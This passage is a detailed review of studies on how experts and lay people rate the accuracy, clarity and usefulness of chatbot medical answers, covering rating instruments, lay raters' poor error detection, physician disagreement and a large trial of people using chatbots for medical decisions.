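Several teams have designed new instruments for chatbots, and most of these have raters judge accuracy directly. Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2024) present one, QAMAI, in *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool*. Raters score six items from 1 to 5: accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources and usefulness. QAMAI was inspired by the modified DISCERN, according to *AI-Driven Information for Relatives of Patients with Malignant Middle Cerebral Artery Infarction*, but for its first item raters score how far they agree that the information is accurate and up to date.

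Including accuracy in a total score gives it little weight. An answer with the lowest score for accuracy and full marks for everything else would get 26 out of 30 on QAMAI. Even an expert who recognised the false sentence about simvastatin could therefore give the reply a high total, so anyone who uses QAMAI to look for dangerous answers needs to check the accuracy score separately.

*Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality* introduced CLEAR, which has five items, including completeness, lack of false information and supporting evidence. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* criticises CLEAR's testing for relying on a small group of similar health professionals and on artificial statements. In *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline*, four models averaged between 4.04 and 4.19 out of 5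 for lack of false information. Their average scores for completeness varied more, from 3.96 to 4.43.

The QUEST human-evaluation framework offers principles for planning human evaluations of language models in health care, and researchers write their own questions from them. It is unrelated to the website tool of the same name. *Generative AI in consumer health* describes RECAP, a similar set of headings, such as clarity, adaptability and safety, for judging answers given to consumers.

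OMNI is the newest and most detailed instrument. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) argue that older instruments miss qualities that matter for AI, such as whether an answer follows instructions, suits the user's circumstances or pressures the user. OMNI has ten items, each with four possible ratings, and is intended for experts.

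| Instrument | Asks about accuracy? | Basis or testing | Lay people in its validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified DISCERN | No | No validated version for AI answers | No |
| QAMAI | Yes | Clinicians | No |
| CLEAR | Yes | A small group of health professionals | No |
| QUEST framework | Yes | A review of earlier evaluations | No |
| RECAP | Yes | Clinical experience and observed problems | No |
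| OMNI | Yes | 23 experts and 15 clinicians | No |

Even clinicians found OMNI hard to apply consistently. When several rated the same material, any two clinicians chose the same one of the four options 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. When the team counted only whether both ratings were positive or both negative, agreement rose to between 59% and 80%, but chance alone would give at least 50%. Other measures of agreement were more favourable because many disagreements were between neighbouring options.

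The website instruments left out accuracy so that lay people could use them. The new instruments include it, but most lay raters can only guess whether an answer is accurate, so a team that wants ratings from patients has to choose different questions. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* drew on the QUEST framework and asked patients whether they were satisfied with an answer, understood it, trusted it and found it reassuring. Patients are the best judges of all four, but an answer that wrongly says a drug combination is safe could do well on every one.

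## Can lay people tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones?

To test whether lay raters notice medical errors, researchers have to show them answers that physicians have already judged for accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did this in three experiments with 300 people, reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). The final version appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

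### Ninety answers from GPT-3 and from doctors

The team took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer each one. Four physicians judged whether everything in each AI answer was accurate. Based on their judgments, the team classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The experiments used 30 AI answers from each group and 30 of the doctors' original answers.

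One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". This sounds suitably cautious, and a lay reader has no obvious reason to doubt it.

In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten of the 90 answers without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and scored their other reactions from 1 to 5.

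| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| "I understand the response" | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Raters rated the high-accuracy AI answers slightly better than the low-accuracy ones in every row. If a rater compared one answer from each group and picked the one they had called valid, choosing at random when both got the same verdict, they would pick the high-accuracy answer 54% of the time. Picking by trust score would raise this to about 56%, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

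Even these small gaps could be due to chance. The p-value for the difference between the two groups of AI answers was 0.12 for validity, 0.16 for trust and 0.18 for completeness. Each average comes from roughly 300 ratings of only 30 answers, and a different 30 might have produced a wider gap or none. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether lay raters have a modest ability to detect inaccurate answers or none.

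Shekar and colleagues mostly emphasise comparisons with the doctors' answers, which raters scored roughly the same as low-accuracy AI answers. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it sounds, because raters may have marked the doctors' answers down for the writing. Those that the paper reproduces contain misspellings and broken sentences, and raters found the doctors' answers significantly harder to understand than either kind of AI answer.

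### How inaccurate were the low-accuracy answers?

The four physicians rated each answer "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1), for a total of 4 to 12. A total of 9 or less counted as low accuracy. One "yes" and three "maybes" add up to 9, so an answer could be classed as low accuracy without any physician calling it inaccurate. "Maybe" was for information that was open to debate or depended on the situation, so a lay rater who called such an answer valid was not clearly wrong.

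These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians later judged the same AI answers and the doctors' answers without knowing the source. The table compares their ratings with those of three of the original four physicians, on a scale from 3 to 9.

| Average accuracy score | AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who knew the source | 7.00 | 8.12 |
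| Physicians who did not | 8.11 | 8.24 |

The original physicians seem to have marked down the AI answers in particular. They were probably not stricter in general, since both groups scored the doctors' answers about the same. According to the published abstract, experts found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors' answers, but neither row of averages supports that.

If the physicians who didn't know the source were right, some of the lay raters' apparent mistakes were not mistakes. These physicians' scores for the AI answers averaged 8.11, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Whatever the shape of the distribution, no more than 17% of the answers can have scored 6 or less, the cut-off for low accuracy with three physicians. That is at most 25 of the 150 answers, but the experiment used 30 low-accuracy answers, so at least five of those would have scored above the cut-off.

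The true rejection rate could be much higher. If half of the 30 answers were actually sound, and lay raters rejected those as rarely as other sound answers, they must have rejected about 21% of the truly inaccurate ones to produce the observed 13%. They would still have missed about four in five inaccurate answers.

The wording of the question may also have led some raters to approve answers too easily, because "Is this a valid response?" can mean "Is it correct?" or merely "Does it answer the question?". The raters were members of an online panel imagining themselves as the patient. A person with the condition might know more about it or be more eager to believe good news.

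The abstract also calls some of the advice potentially harmful, though the physicians scored only accuracy, completeness and how definite each answer was. An error about how to tape a finger would therefore count against a lay rater as much as an error about a dangerous drug combination.

### When is a lay warning worth acting on?

If a "not valid" verdict counts as a flag, a lay rater in the main experiment flagged 13% of low-accuracy answers and 5% of high-accuracy ones. For a base rate of error *p*:

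share of flags that are right = 0.13*p* / (0.13*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The table applies the formula to 10,000 answers. The 44% is the share of low-accuracy answers in Shekar and colleagues' full set. The 24% comes from Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* (2026), in which physicians judged 76.2% of chatbot answers to 212 health prompts accurate. Those answers came from older models such as ChatGPT-4o and were collected in a contest whose prizes included one for the most harmful response, so newer models in ordinary use may err less often.

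| Base rate of error | Inaccurate answers flagged | Accurate answers flagged | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 572 | 280 | 67% | 42% |
| 24% | 312 | 380 | 45% | 22% |
| 5% | 65 | 475 | 12% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 13 | 495 | 3% | 0.9% |

Two in three flags on GPT-3's answers would correctly identify an error. For a model that errs 5% of the time, only about one in eight (12%) would, because an equally skilled rater would see far more accurate answers and flag more of them by mistake. Flagged answers would still be wrong more often than the model's answers overall, but someone who investigated every flag would spend most of the time on accurate answers.

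A lay person's approval is little reassurance that an answer is accurate, whether errors are common or rare. The chance of an error is 44% for any GPT-3 answer and 42% for one that a lay person approves. For the better model, it is 5% and 4.6%. A patient who accepts an answer from the better model is much safer than one who accepts an answer from GPT-3, but almost entirely because the better model makes fewer errors.

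The calculation assumes that the two flag rates stay the same as models improve. If a better model stops making obvious mistakes, its remaining errors may be harder to notice. If the flag rate for inaccurate answers fell from 13% to 8%, and 5% of answers were inaccurate, only one flag in 13 would be correct. Clearer writing could make flags more reliable by giving raters fewer reasons to doubt accurate answers. If raters flagged only 2% of accurate answers and still caught 13% of inaccurate ones, one flag in four would be correct.

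### Raters who caught most of the errors

Lay raters did much better in the online survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In August 2025, 115 adults, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 short chatbot answers about five health problems. Ten answers were accurate and five were not. For each answer, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I think the advice is accurate".

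They rejected 58% of the inaccurate answers and 14% of the accurate ones. By the coin-toss rule above, that would let a rater pick the accurate answer from a pair 72% of the time. The results varied widely between the five errors:

| Inaccurate answer about | Called inaccurate | Neutral | Called accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |
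| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |

Denecke and Gabarron's figures show nearly the opposite of their suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily for conditions they know are risky, such as chest pain, than for heartburn or a rash. The wording of each answer may matter more than the condition. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", a sweeping claim that invites doubt. The headache answer gave the cause as "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. Most people have had a headache like that, and more than a third of participants accepted the advice.

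The design also gave raters some help. The researchers had an AI tool write the answers, including deliberate errors, and showed them to everyone in the same order. In the published numbering, each false answer comes between two accurate ones about the same problem. Someone who has just read that chest pain could be a heart attack can notice that the next answer contradicts it. A patient with a single chatbot answer can't make that comparison. The researchers, who are not described as clinicians, also decided themselves which answers were accurate, without checking them against clinical guidelines.

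If 5% of answers contained errors, these raters would still be right only about 18% of the time when they flagged an answer. They would catch more than four times as many errors as the raters in Shekar and colleagues' experiment, but also flag nearly three times as many good answers.

### Errors inside longer answers

GPT-3's answers averaged just over 40 words, so raters had few statements to check. Chatbots now often write several paragraphs, most of which may be correct. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied errors in 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Annotators rated each answer as a whole, then checked it section by section for factual errors.

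Medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed sections where the annotators disagreed or where GPT-5 had found a possible error that the annotators had missed. A single annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors that these reviewers confirmed. The annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers, and all three groups missed most of the errors. The students and AI researchers were told to consult at least one source.

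Most patients have less medical knowledge than these annotators and read less systematically, so they would probably do no better. The 20% is a rough figure, because it depends on what counts as an error. Reviewers saw the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before making a final decision, so a persuasive comment could have led them to confirm an error that was not there. The reviewers also often disagreed with one another.

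The overall ratings did not reflect many of the errors. Answers with a larger share of faulty sections tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was loose (−0.39). Most answers that had at least three sections and the highest possible overall rating contained at least one faulty section, and in some of them more than half of the sections were faulty.

Length cannot be the only reason, because even among answers of one or two sections in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". A direct test of whether length makes errors harder to see would lengthen an answer while keeping its medical content the same, but neither this study nor the other two did this.

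### Three chatbots from 2025

Afolabi and colleagues tested models much stronger than GPT-3. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. The raters did not know which model had written which answer. All scores in the table run from 1 to 5, and higher is better except for harm, where lower is better.

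| Raters | Quality | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five physicians | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Five physicians | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Five physicians | Potential harm | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Ten lay people | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ten lay people | Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ten lay people | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

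ChatGPT-5 led Gemini by 0.54 points on physicians' accuracy scores but by only 0.15 on lay participants' trust scores. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay participants found the three models comparably good, which fits the trust scores well. On actionability, however, lay participants ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did, with a wider gap (0.71 points) than in the physicians' accuracy scores. They reversed that order on ease of understanding.

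Lay raters could therefore prefer either ChatGPT-5 or Gemini overall, depending on whether they cared more about clear steps or easy reading. Neither preference would show that they had noticed a difference in accuracy, even if it matched the physicians' ranking.

The lay group's instructions defined trustworthiness as whether an answer sounded reliable and believable, and an inaccurate answer can sound that way too. The similar trust scores show that sounding believable was a poor guide to which model physicians considered more accurate. They don't show how well the same ten people would have done if asked to look for errors.

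Across individual answers, the correlation between lay trust and physician-rated accuracy was 0.03 for ChatGPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. With 30 answers per model, the 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.39 for ChatGPT-5 and from 0.14 to 0.71 for Gemini. The intervals overlap, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

Disagreement within each group also limited these correlations. The ICC of the averaged scores was about 0.5 for both the physicians and the lay group. If it was also about 0.5 for the trust and accuracy ratings, the correlation between them would be only about 0.5 even if the two groups' underlying opinions matched perfectly. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an averaged ICC of 0.50 from ten people implies an ICC of about 0.09 for one person, so a single lay rating in this study was mostly noise.

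For ChatGPT-5, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate were harder for lay raters to understand (a correlation of −0.37). The same was true of more complete answers (−0.38). Extra medical detail could explain both results, but Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 such correlations, so about two would reach statistical significance by chance.

With so few raters, one unusually trusting or suspicious person can shift the results. The ten lay raters were about 25 years old on average, nine lived in Europe, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. Older patients or people with a long-term illness might react differently to the same answers.

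### Confident wording and plausible errors

A confident tone might make a false answer more convincing. In their survey, Denecke and Gabarron included answers with confident and tentative wording and asked participants to rate how confident the chatbot sounded from 1 to 7. The averages below combine their published scores for individual answers.

| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
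| Accurate answers | 5.39 | 5.33 |
| Inaccurate answers | 4.01 | 4.10 |

How confident an answer sounded to participants depended much more on its accuracy than on its wording, which had almost no effect. A false answer in firm language sounded less confident to them than a true answer full of hedges. They may have been reporting their own confidence in the advice rather than the chatbot's tone. If so, asking lay raters to score tone and content separately may not produce two separate measurements.

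Participants rejected 69% of the inaccurate answers with confident wording and 42% of those with tentative wording. Hedging may have made the inaccurate answers more acceptable, since it is harder to object to "probably" than to "never". But there were only three confident inaccurate answers and two tentative ones, and they were about different health problems, so the difference could equally come from the medical content.

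Disclaimers did not reliably make participants more cautious either. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for those without. The disclaimers varied in wording and appeared on different advice, so their effect is hard to isolate.

Plausibility seems to matter more than tone. In a study of 1,502 US adults, Landrum and colleagues found that accurate but counterintuitive advice got an average credibility score of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for advice that matched common expectations. The gap was larger when the stakes seemed higher, at 0.48 points for advice about chest discomfort compared with 0.20 for advice about diet and cholesterol.

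Common sense therefore helps lay raters reject an absurd claim about heartburn, but it also leads them to doubt surprising but true advice. It does not help them catch an error that sounds ordinary, such as the false reply about simvastatin.

Health literacy did not predict trust in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, and neither did age or previous use of chatbots for medical advice. This is a weak test of whether knowledgeable people are better at detecting errors, because the analysis measured whether people with higher health literacy trusted the answers more overall. Someone who trusted accurate answers more and inaccurate ones less could have the same average trust as someone who couldn't tell them apart.

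The measure of health literacy was also limited. Participants rated their own confidence in understanding health information, and 109 of the 115 chose one of the three confident options. A test of medical knowledge with enough high and low scorers could give a different result.

### Does the name on the answer matter?

People often cannot tell whether a doctor or an AI wrote an answer. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, 98 participants identified the source correctly 50% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) cites a study in which people were correct about 65% of the time. But recognising a chatbot's style is a different skill from recognising a medical error, and a person could have one without the other.

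Shekar and colleagues also told 100 new participants that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, whatever their real source. High-accuracy AI answers got an average trust score of 4.55 with the doctor label and 4.10 with either of the other labels. For low-accuracy AI answers, the scores were 4.09 with the doctor label and 3.93 with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance.

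The team interprets this as a combined effect of a trusted source and an accurate answer. If the team is right, a doctor's name does not make bad advice more persuasive, which would be encouraging. But finding a significant effect for one group of answers and not the other does not show that the label affected them differently, and the team reports no direct test of the difference.

The labels hardly changed the yes-or-no verdicts. Participants flagged 10% to 14% of the low-accuracy answers and 4% to 5% of the high-accuracy ones, depending on the label. These rates are close to the 13% and 5% from the main experiment, so they do not depend on one particular group of raters. But both experiments used the same AI answers, so it is still uncertain whether the rates would hold for other answers.

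In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, participants gave advice an average credibility score of 3.53 if they believed it came from a human nurse, 3.21 if they believed it came from ChatGPT and 3.13 for a specialised "AI nurse". Attributing advice to ChatGPT instead of the human nurse lowered its score about as much as making the advice counterintuitive did. Participants who were more sceptical of doctors tended to consider the AI nurse more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18 and did not appear for ChatGPT.

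By contrast, *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* found that people often overlooked the source and that it rarely influenced their ratings even when they noticed it. The study was an online experiment about nutrition with 828 participants. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not name the source, which probably made the label's effect look stronger than it would be for casual readers. Nutrition advice may also seem less risky than advice about chest pain.

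### When the reader also writes the question

In all these rating studies, the question was fixed before the rater saw the answer. A patient using a chatbot has to decide what to tell it, and may leave out the most important symptom. The answer can then be wrong for the patient even if it is reasonable given the question, and the patient may not know that the missing detail was important.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested this fuller task with 1,298 people, who worked through medical scenarios using GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or another source of help. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, participants using a chatbot correctly identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time, while the chatbots did much better when researchers gave them the scenarios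 directly.

These figures show that a chatbot's accuracy on complete questions can overstate how often its users reach the right decision. They do not measure how well people rate answers, because a wrong decision could come from a poor question, a poor answer or a misunderstanding. A lay rater who reads only someone else's well-written question and the finished answer would miss errors that began with what the patient left out.

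## How firm is the expert standard, and what can patients judge that experts cannot?

The share of errors that lay raters catch depends on who decided which answers contained errors. In most studies of AI answers, a small group of physicians decided, and physicians disagree with one another too. They can also share a bias. For example, physicians who knew that an AI had written an answer scored it lower.

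### How often physicians disagree

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave ten physicians a very simple marking task. Five language models had filled in the missing term in exam-style questions like "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___". The physicians all marked the models' answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect. They could see a reference answer, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise.

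On average, two physicians gave the same verdict on 84% of answers (kappa 0.61). Each physician matched the majority of the other nine on 88% of answers (kappa 0.71). They agreed much less on whether a question was easy, medium or hard. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters, was 0.21 for difficulty.

The researchers deliberately chose many questions for which no model had matched the reference answer word for word, which probably left more borderline answers than usual. But a single term is much easier to mark than several paragraphs of advice, so physicians may well agree less on ordinary chatbot answers.

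In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed longer answers from HealthBench, a large test in which physicians check AI health answers against specific criteria. The physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Few were unusually strict or lenient, and differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest graders would hardly reduce disagreement.

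Physicians disagreed more often when the patient's message was ambiguous or lacked context (28% of cases) than when the message was clear (13%) or when only the medical knowledge was uncertain (also 13%). These categories account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

### The qualities experts agree on least

The rating format also affects agreement. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) took 100 real patient questions and collected three answers to each, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three of the study's six physicians rated each of the 300 answers, as a whole and sentence by sentence. The table shows their agreement, with two figures for the sentence ratings because the team scored these in two ways.

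| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A physician can check a single sentence against the evidence, but its relevance often depends on the sentences around it. Risks are hard to rate in both single sentences and whole answers, because raters have to think of warnings the answer should have included, and each physician may think of different ones.

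The team measured agreement on correctness with Randolph's kappa, which equals prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) when there are two options. This statistic can be high when raters put almost everything in one category. Raters considered almost all the sentences correct, so the high figures don't show that they would find the same rare error.

Experts may also favour longer answers. The physicians' answers were the shortest on average, and they scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when rated whole but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality. The short answers may instead have left out something important, which rating one sentence at a time would not reveal.

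Rating an answer sentence by sentence took nearly eight minutes, compared with four for rating it as a whole. The team found that rating only three sentences gave similar results at about half the cost. Sampling is reasonable for comparing models but risky for checking a single answer. The longer simvastatin reply has 15 sentences, so a random sample of three would miss the dangerous one four times in five.

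Agreement was much lower in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers on mental health after 90 minutes of joint training. The ICC for a single rater was 0.30 for active listening, 0.20 for correctness, 0.19 for the severity of possible harm and 0.09 for how clearly the answer set out the chatbot's limits. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on ADHD.

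Interviews helped explain the lowest figure. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for setting out limits, because this rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A lay rater could agree with either of them without making a medical mistake.

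Clinicians agreed more about suicide in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where they sorted chatbot behaviour into categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Their agreement was about 0.77. The clearer categories may have helped, but the two studies also used different material.

Agreement also tends to be higher when the answers differ widely in quality. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, a study of questions about rare diseases, experts' ICCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 and were highest for correctness. One of the models they rated, BioMistral 7B, was clearly worse than the doctors. Three physiotherapists reached an averaged ICC of 0.83 in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, but they compared only one AI answer of about 290 words with one human answer of about 55.

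### How expert errors change a lay rater's score

Mistakes in the expert standard make good lay raters look worse. Suppose each physician gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, independently of the others. Two physicians then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

The 84% agreement in the German study gives an *e* of about 0.09. A lay rater who was always right would therefore seem wrong on about 9% of answers when compared with one physician.

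The effect is much larger for the share of errors caught. If 50 of 1,000 answers are inaccurate, a physician with this error rate would correctly label about 46 of them inaccurate, but would also mislabel about 83 accurate ones. Of these 129 answers, the perfect lay rater would flag only the 46 that are inaccurate, and so would appear to catch 36% of the errors. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

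| Base rate of error | Perfect rater's apparent catch rate, one physician as standard | Majority of three physicians as standard |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 89% | 97% |
| 5% | 36% | 71% |

Random errors of this size cannot explain why lay raters flagged only 13% of the low-accuracy answers from GPT-3, since the base rate there was 44%. But the same errors could seriously distort a study of a model that seldom errs, especially if a single physician set the standard.

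The table probably overstates how much a second and third physician would help. If physicians' errors were independent, each German physician should have matched the majority of the other nine on about 91% of answers, but the actual figure was 88%. Physicians seem to disagree on some answers no matter how many of them vote. Researchers can report lay raters' results on these answers separately.

The German comparison of each physician with the other nine also gives lay raters a fairer target than perfect agreement. A typical physician matched the majority on 88% of answers, so a lay rater who matched it on 80% would be 8 percentage points behind. The physicians' disagreement doesn't justify approving simvastatin with clarithromycin, though, because official guidance clearly advises against taking them together.

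### What the reader knows

Patients often have context that the physicians grading an answer lack. The man with the chest infection knows which statin is in his cupboard, whether he has had muscle pain, and whether he can reach a pharmacy tonight. He can tell if a reply assumes something untrue about him. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), lay people valued a chatbot that asked about their circumstances first, even if this delayed the answer by several turns.

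But if the man doesn't know that statins differ in their interactions, he won't object when the chatbot fails to ask which one he takes.

Patients are also the best people to test whether an explanation is clear. A pharmacist would take "stop simvastatin while you take clarithromycin" to mean that the patient should restart simvastatin afterwards, but a patient might stop taking it for good. Raters can use PEMAT to predict such problems from the wording and layout, but asking patients to explain the advice in their own words tests their understanding directly.

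A reader can also judge whether the next step is clear. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes chatbot answers that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Each part may be medically relevant, but the reader can still not know whether to stay at home or go to hospital. An expert who gives credit for each relevant point could easily overlook that confusion.

Patients can know what to do next without knowing whether it is safe. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, surgeons and lay volunteers rated explanations that included treatment advice. Guidance on next steps was among the qualities volunteers rated more favourably. But ChatGPT had no information about the patient's symptoms, age or physical examination, and the researchers did not separately check whether the treatment advice was safe.

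Patients' ratings of completeness also need careful interpretation. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers about weight-loss surgery on a combined measure of completeness and satisfaction, giving AI answers 4.5 and physicians' answers 3.4. The higher score may mean that the AI answers dealt better with the patients' questions, but it doesn't show that they left out fewer warnings.

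### What 1,298 people did with a chatbot's help

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best action for each. The five possible actions ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

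The researchers randomly assigned the participants, all UK adults, to use one of three chatbots or any method they would normally use at home. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose an action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
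| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Chatbot users were no better at choosing the right action than the control group, who mostly used search engines or trusted websites such as the NHS's. Chatbot users were also worse at naming a relevant condition; the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

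In some conversations, the right condition never came up, often because the model lacked information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out details needed for a correct answer. Only seven of these 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as giving a participant the Australian emergency number.

Participants also failed to use many of the correct suggestions they received. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 39% were on the list, so they did only slightly better than someone picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

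Experts grading the models' answers to the full scenarios would have missed both problems, because those answers nearly always named a relevant condition. Experts reading the real conversations would have caught some failures. One participant described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o recommended self-care. A doctor should recognise the danger from the text alone.

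Other failures wouldn't show in the text. A participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor who saw only the conversation might consider the reply reasonable. The conversation also wouldn't show that someone had read the right suggestion and then chosen another.

GPT-4o was not a good substitute for human participants. When it played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios real users would find hardest to diagnose.

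The models are now old, since participants used them between August and October 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the percentages should not be applied to current chatbots. But better medical knowledge alone would not fix the main problem with naming conditions, because the old models already named them well when given the full scenario.

More recent work suggests that chatbots still have problems both with giving medical advice and with asking patients questions. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of clear emergencies and too much care in 65% of cases that people could manage at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that evaluators should separately test whether a chatbot gathers the missing information before giving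 advice.

### Liking, understanding and acting

A patient can like an answer, understand it and still act wrongly. The man with the two boxes of tablets might respond to three possible replies like this:

| Reply | Likes it? | Understands it? | Acts safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly message telling him to take both medicines | Yes | Yes | No |
| An accurate explanation full of enzyme names | No | No | Only if he asks a pharmacist |
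| "Stop simvastatin until you finish the antibiotic, then restart it" | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Patients' ratings measure whether they like a reply, and a comprehension test measures whether they can explain it. A patient could get full marks on the test by correctly repeating dangerous advice from a friendly reply. Only the patient's decision about what to do shows whether the reply helped them act safely.

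Readers' satisfaction and understanding can improve together, but they don't always. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, people were more satisfied with the AI-written hospital letter than with the traditional one and understood it better. Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, found that readers rated AI and human summaries similarly but understood the AI ones less well.

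*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured comprehension and perceived quality in 50 people without medical training. Each person read three expert-written summaries of medical research and three that an AI had adapted to their questions. The AI summaries had higher average scores on both measures, but a person's ratings had almost no correlation with that person's comprehension (between −0.08 and 0.08).

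With only 50 people, a correlation of 0.08 could reflect a true value of up to about 0.35. Many participants also got perfect comprehension scores for the AI summaries, which would hide differences in understanding. Average ratings were still higher for the version that readers understood better, but one person's high rating was little evidence that they had understood it.

Readers also rated the AI summaries as more faithful to the research, although they had little basis for judging this. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues could verify 64% of the explanations GPT-5.2 added, but only 51% when they gave it a profile of the reader. Adapting an answer to the reader can therefore make it less dependable even if it seems better.

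People can also understand an explanation without preferring it. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, participants answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly but preferred the AI explanation to the original note in 70% of their responses.

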